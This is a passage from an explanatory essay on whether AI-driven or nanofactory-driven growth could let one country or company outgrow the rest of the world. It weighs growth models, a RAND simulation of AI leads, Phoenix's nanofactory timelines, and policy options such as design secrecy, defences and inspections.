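A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone. If two economies double at the same constant rate, neither gains on the other. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if economies grow faster as they get larger, according to

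Y(t) = Y(0) / (1 − k × Y(0) × t)

where Y is output and k sets the speed. Suppose one bloc of countries starts with 60 per cent of world output and the other with 40 per cent, and they neither trade nor copy each other. By the time the larger bloc has grown sixteenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.7-fold, and the larger produces 90 per cent of the total. The formula soon gives infinite output, so it can't hold for long, but this example needs only four doublings.

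The leader needs to start with more than half of world output. A country with a quarter would fall behind if the other countries traded among themselves. The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the most serious obstacle. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside any one country, so companies from the leading country would make a lot of money by using their AI abroad. Factories in other countries would then build the robots these companies designed, and those robots would build more robots there.

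A reader of the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so they wouldn't get 100 times faster just because the leader's progress did. That seems right for stolen documents, but less convincing for products on sale, which a rival's AI could help engineers take apart and copy.

Even one company might conceivably outgrow the rest of the world. If it had $1 trillion of equipment that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion of productive capital elsewhere. Forethought thinks this is unlikely. It estimates that each doubling would take about a year, so the same growth would take about nine years, and the company would have to stay ahead of every other AI developer throughout.

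Economic size may not bring military dominance either. The summary of a Forethought podcast suggests that twice a rival's GDP could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead. But Russia's nuclear weapons still deter the United States, whose economy is more than ten times as large as Russia's at market exchange rates.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates two blocs, one of which gets advanced AI 3 to 24 months before the other. The gap between them eventually closes in about 20 per cent of runs, and the length of the lead hardly changes this share. A longer lead mainly makes the gap larger in the runs where it grows. If investment responds quickly, the leader is at least 100 times as rich as the other bloc after 20 years in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month lead and 62 per cent with a 24-month lead.

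Whether a short lead grows or shrinks depends on feedback. If using AI improves it, and better AI then gets more use, the leader may pull further ahead even while the follower copies its technology. A nanofactory that produced better nanofactories could have a similar effect.

These percentages aren't good estimates of real probabilities. Sytsma draws the annual rate at which a technology gap widens by itself from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. More than 60 per cent of that range is above zero, and any positive value makes the gap grow in the model, whatever the other numbers are. The more useful result is that acting earlier generally helps more than acting forcefully later. Once the leader is five times as rich, moderate restrictions on its technology and hardware prevent a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of cases with it.

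### How much time policymakers would have

Phoenix thinks governments would have too little time to respond after the breakthrough. In an interview about his factory design in *All About Bootstrapping* (Rawstern, 2003), he estimated that a crash programme might build a fabricator in four or five years and a nanofactory about three months later, so "there won't be time for reactive policy-making". His colleague Mike Treder says in the Foresight Institute's *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern* that each factory could make ten thousand more "pretty quickly". At 15 hours a copy, one factory working alone would need 17 years to make that many, but it would take a little over eight days if the copies also made copies.

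Phoenix wrongly expected somebody to have built a fabricator before 2015. His mistake is little evidence of how quickly factories would follow a fabricator, but it means governments have had more time to prepare than he expected. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix regard the time until nanofactories can spread exponentially as a major influence on the risks, and think some international regulation may be necessary.

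Phoenix later changed his mind about who should develop the technology. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he says that an open community of hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government project. The community would progress gradually, giving society time to adjust and making it less likely that one country got far ahead. A secret project might need only ten years and could prepare designs in advance. There might be no warning, because the project could hire competent scientists who weren't well known enough for anyone to notice that they had stopped publishing.

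### Whether to prepare designs early

Designing products early would bring cheap solar power or better medicine sooner, but it would also remove the delay that makes a short lead fairly harmless. In the seven-day example, the leader gets 130 tonnes of products if its designs are ready, but gains no lasting advantage if the designs take six months.

Governments could discourage the most dangerous designs or keep them secret. That would gain time if everyone cooperated, but a secret project could still develop its own designs. Phoenix proposed in 2003 that nanofactories should accept only approved designs, which would keep dangerous ones hard to use even after factories became plentiful. But he recognized that smugglers would need to get only one unrestricted factory across a border, because it could make more.

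Publishing designs would prevent any country from gaining an advantage through a secret library. However, whoever had the first factory could use the published designs immediately, so a week's lead in production would matter again. For weapons, Yudkowsky thinks a short lead would be much more dangerous if fully debugged designs were already public. A profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours adds that wide access to the technology might let individuals make things as destructive as nuclear weapons. Even if only civilian designs were published, the simulators and standard parts behind them would help weapon designers too.

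Another option is to prepare defences first. The Foresight Institute expects defensive machines with built-in AI to be in place before anyone can use nanotechnology for an attack. Phoenix thinks attacking would be much easier than defending, because attackers could choose from so many kinds of weapon. Defences can also frighten other countries. Gubrud's example is deep shelters for a whole population, which would save lives in a nuclear war but might make rivals think the country that built them was preparing to fight one.

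Gubrud would rather have countries reach agreements before a crisis. He suggests inspections to confirm that nobody is building huge stocks of weapons, a ban on weapons in orbit, and early decisions about who owns resources in space and the oceans. Inspections would work better for factories and finished weapons than for designs, but they could reassure governments that a rival with a good library of designs hadn't started building weapons from it.

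80,000 Hours considers the problem less urgent because little money goes into developing the technology. It could quickly become more urgent if a laboratory built a working fabricator, because the first nanofactory would follow about three months later on Phoenix's schedule.
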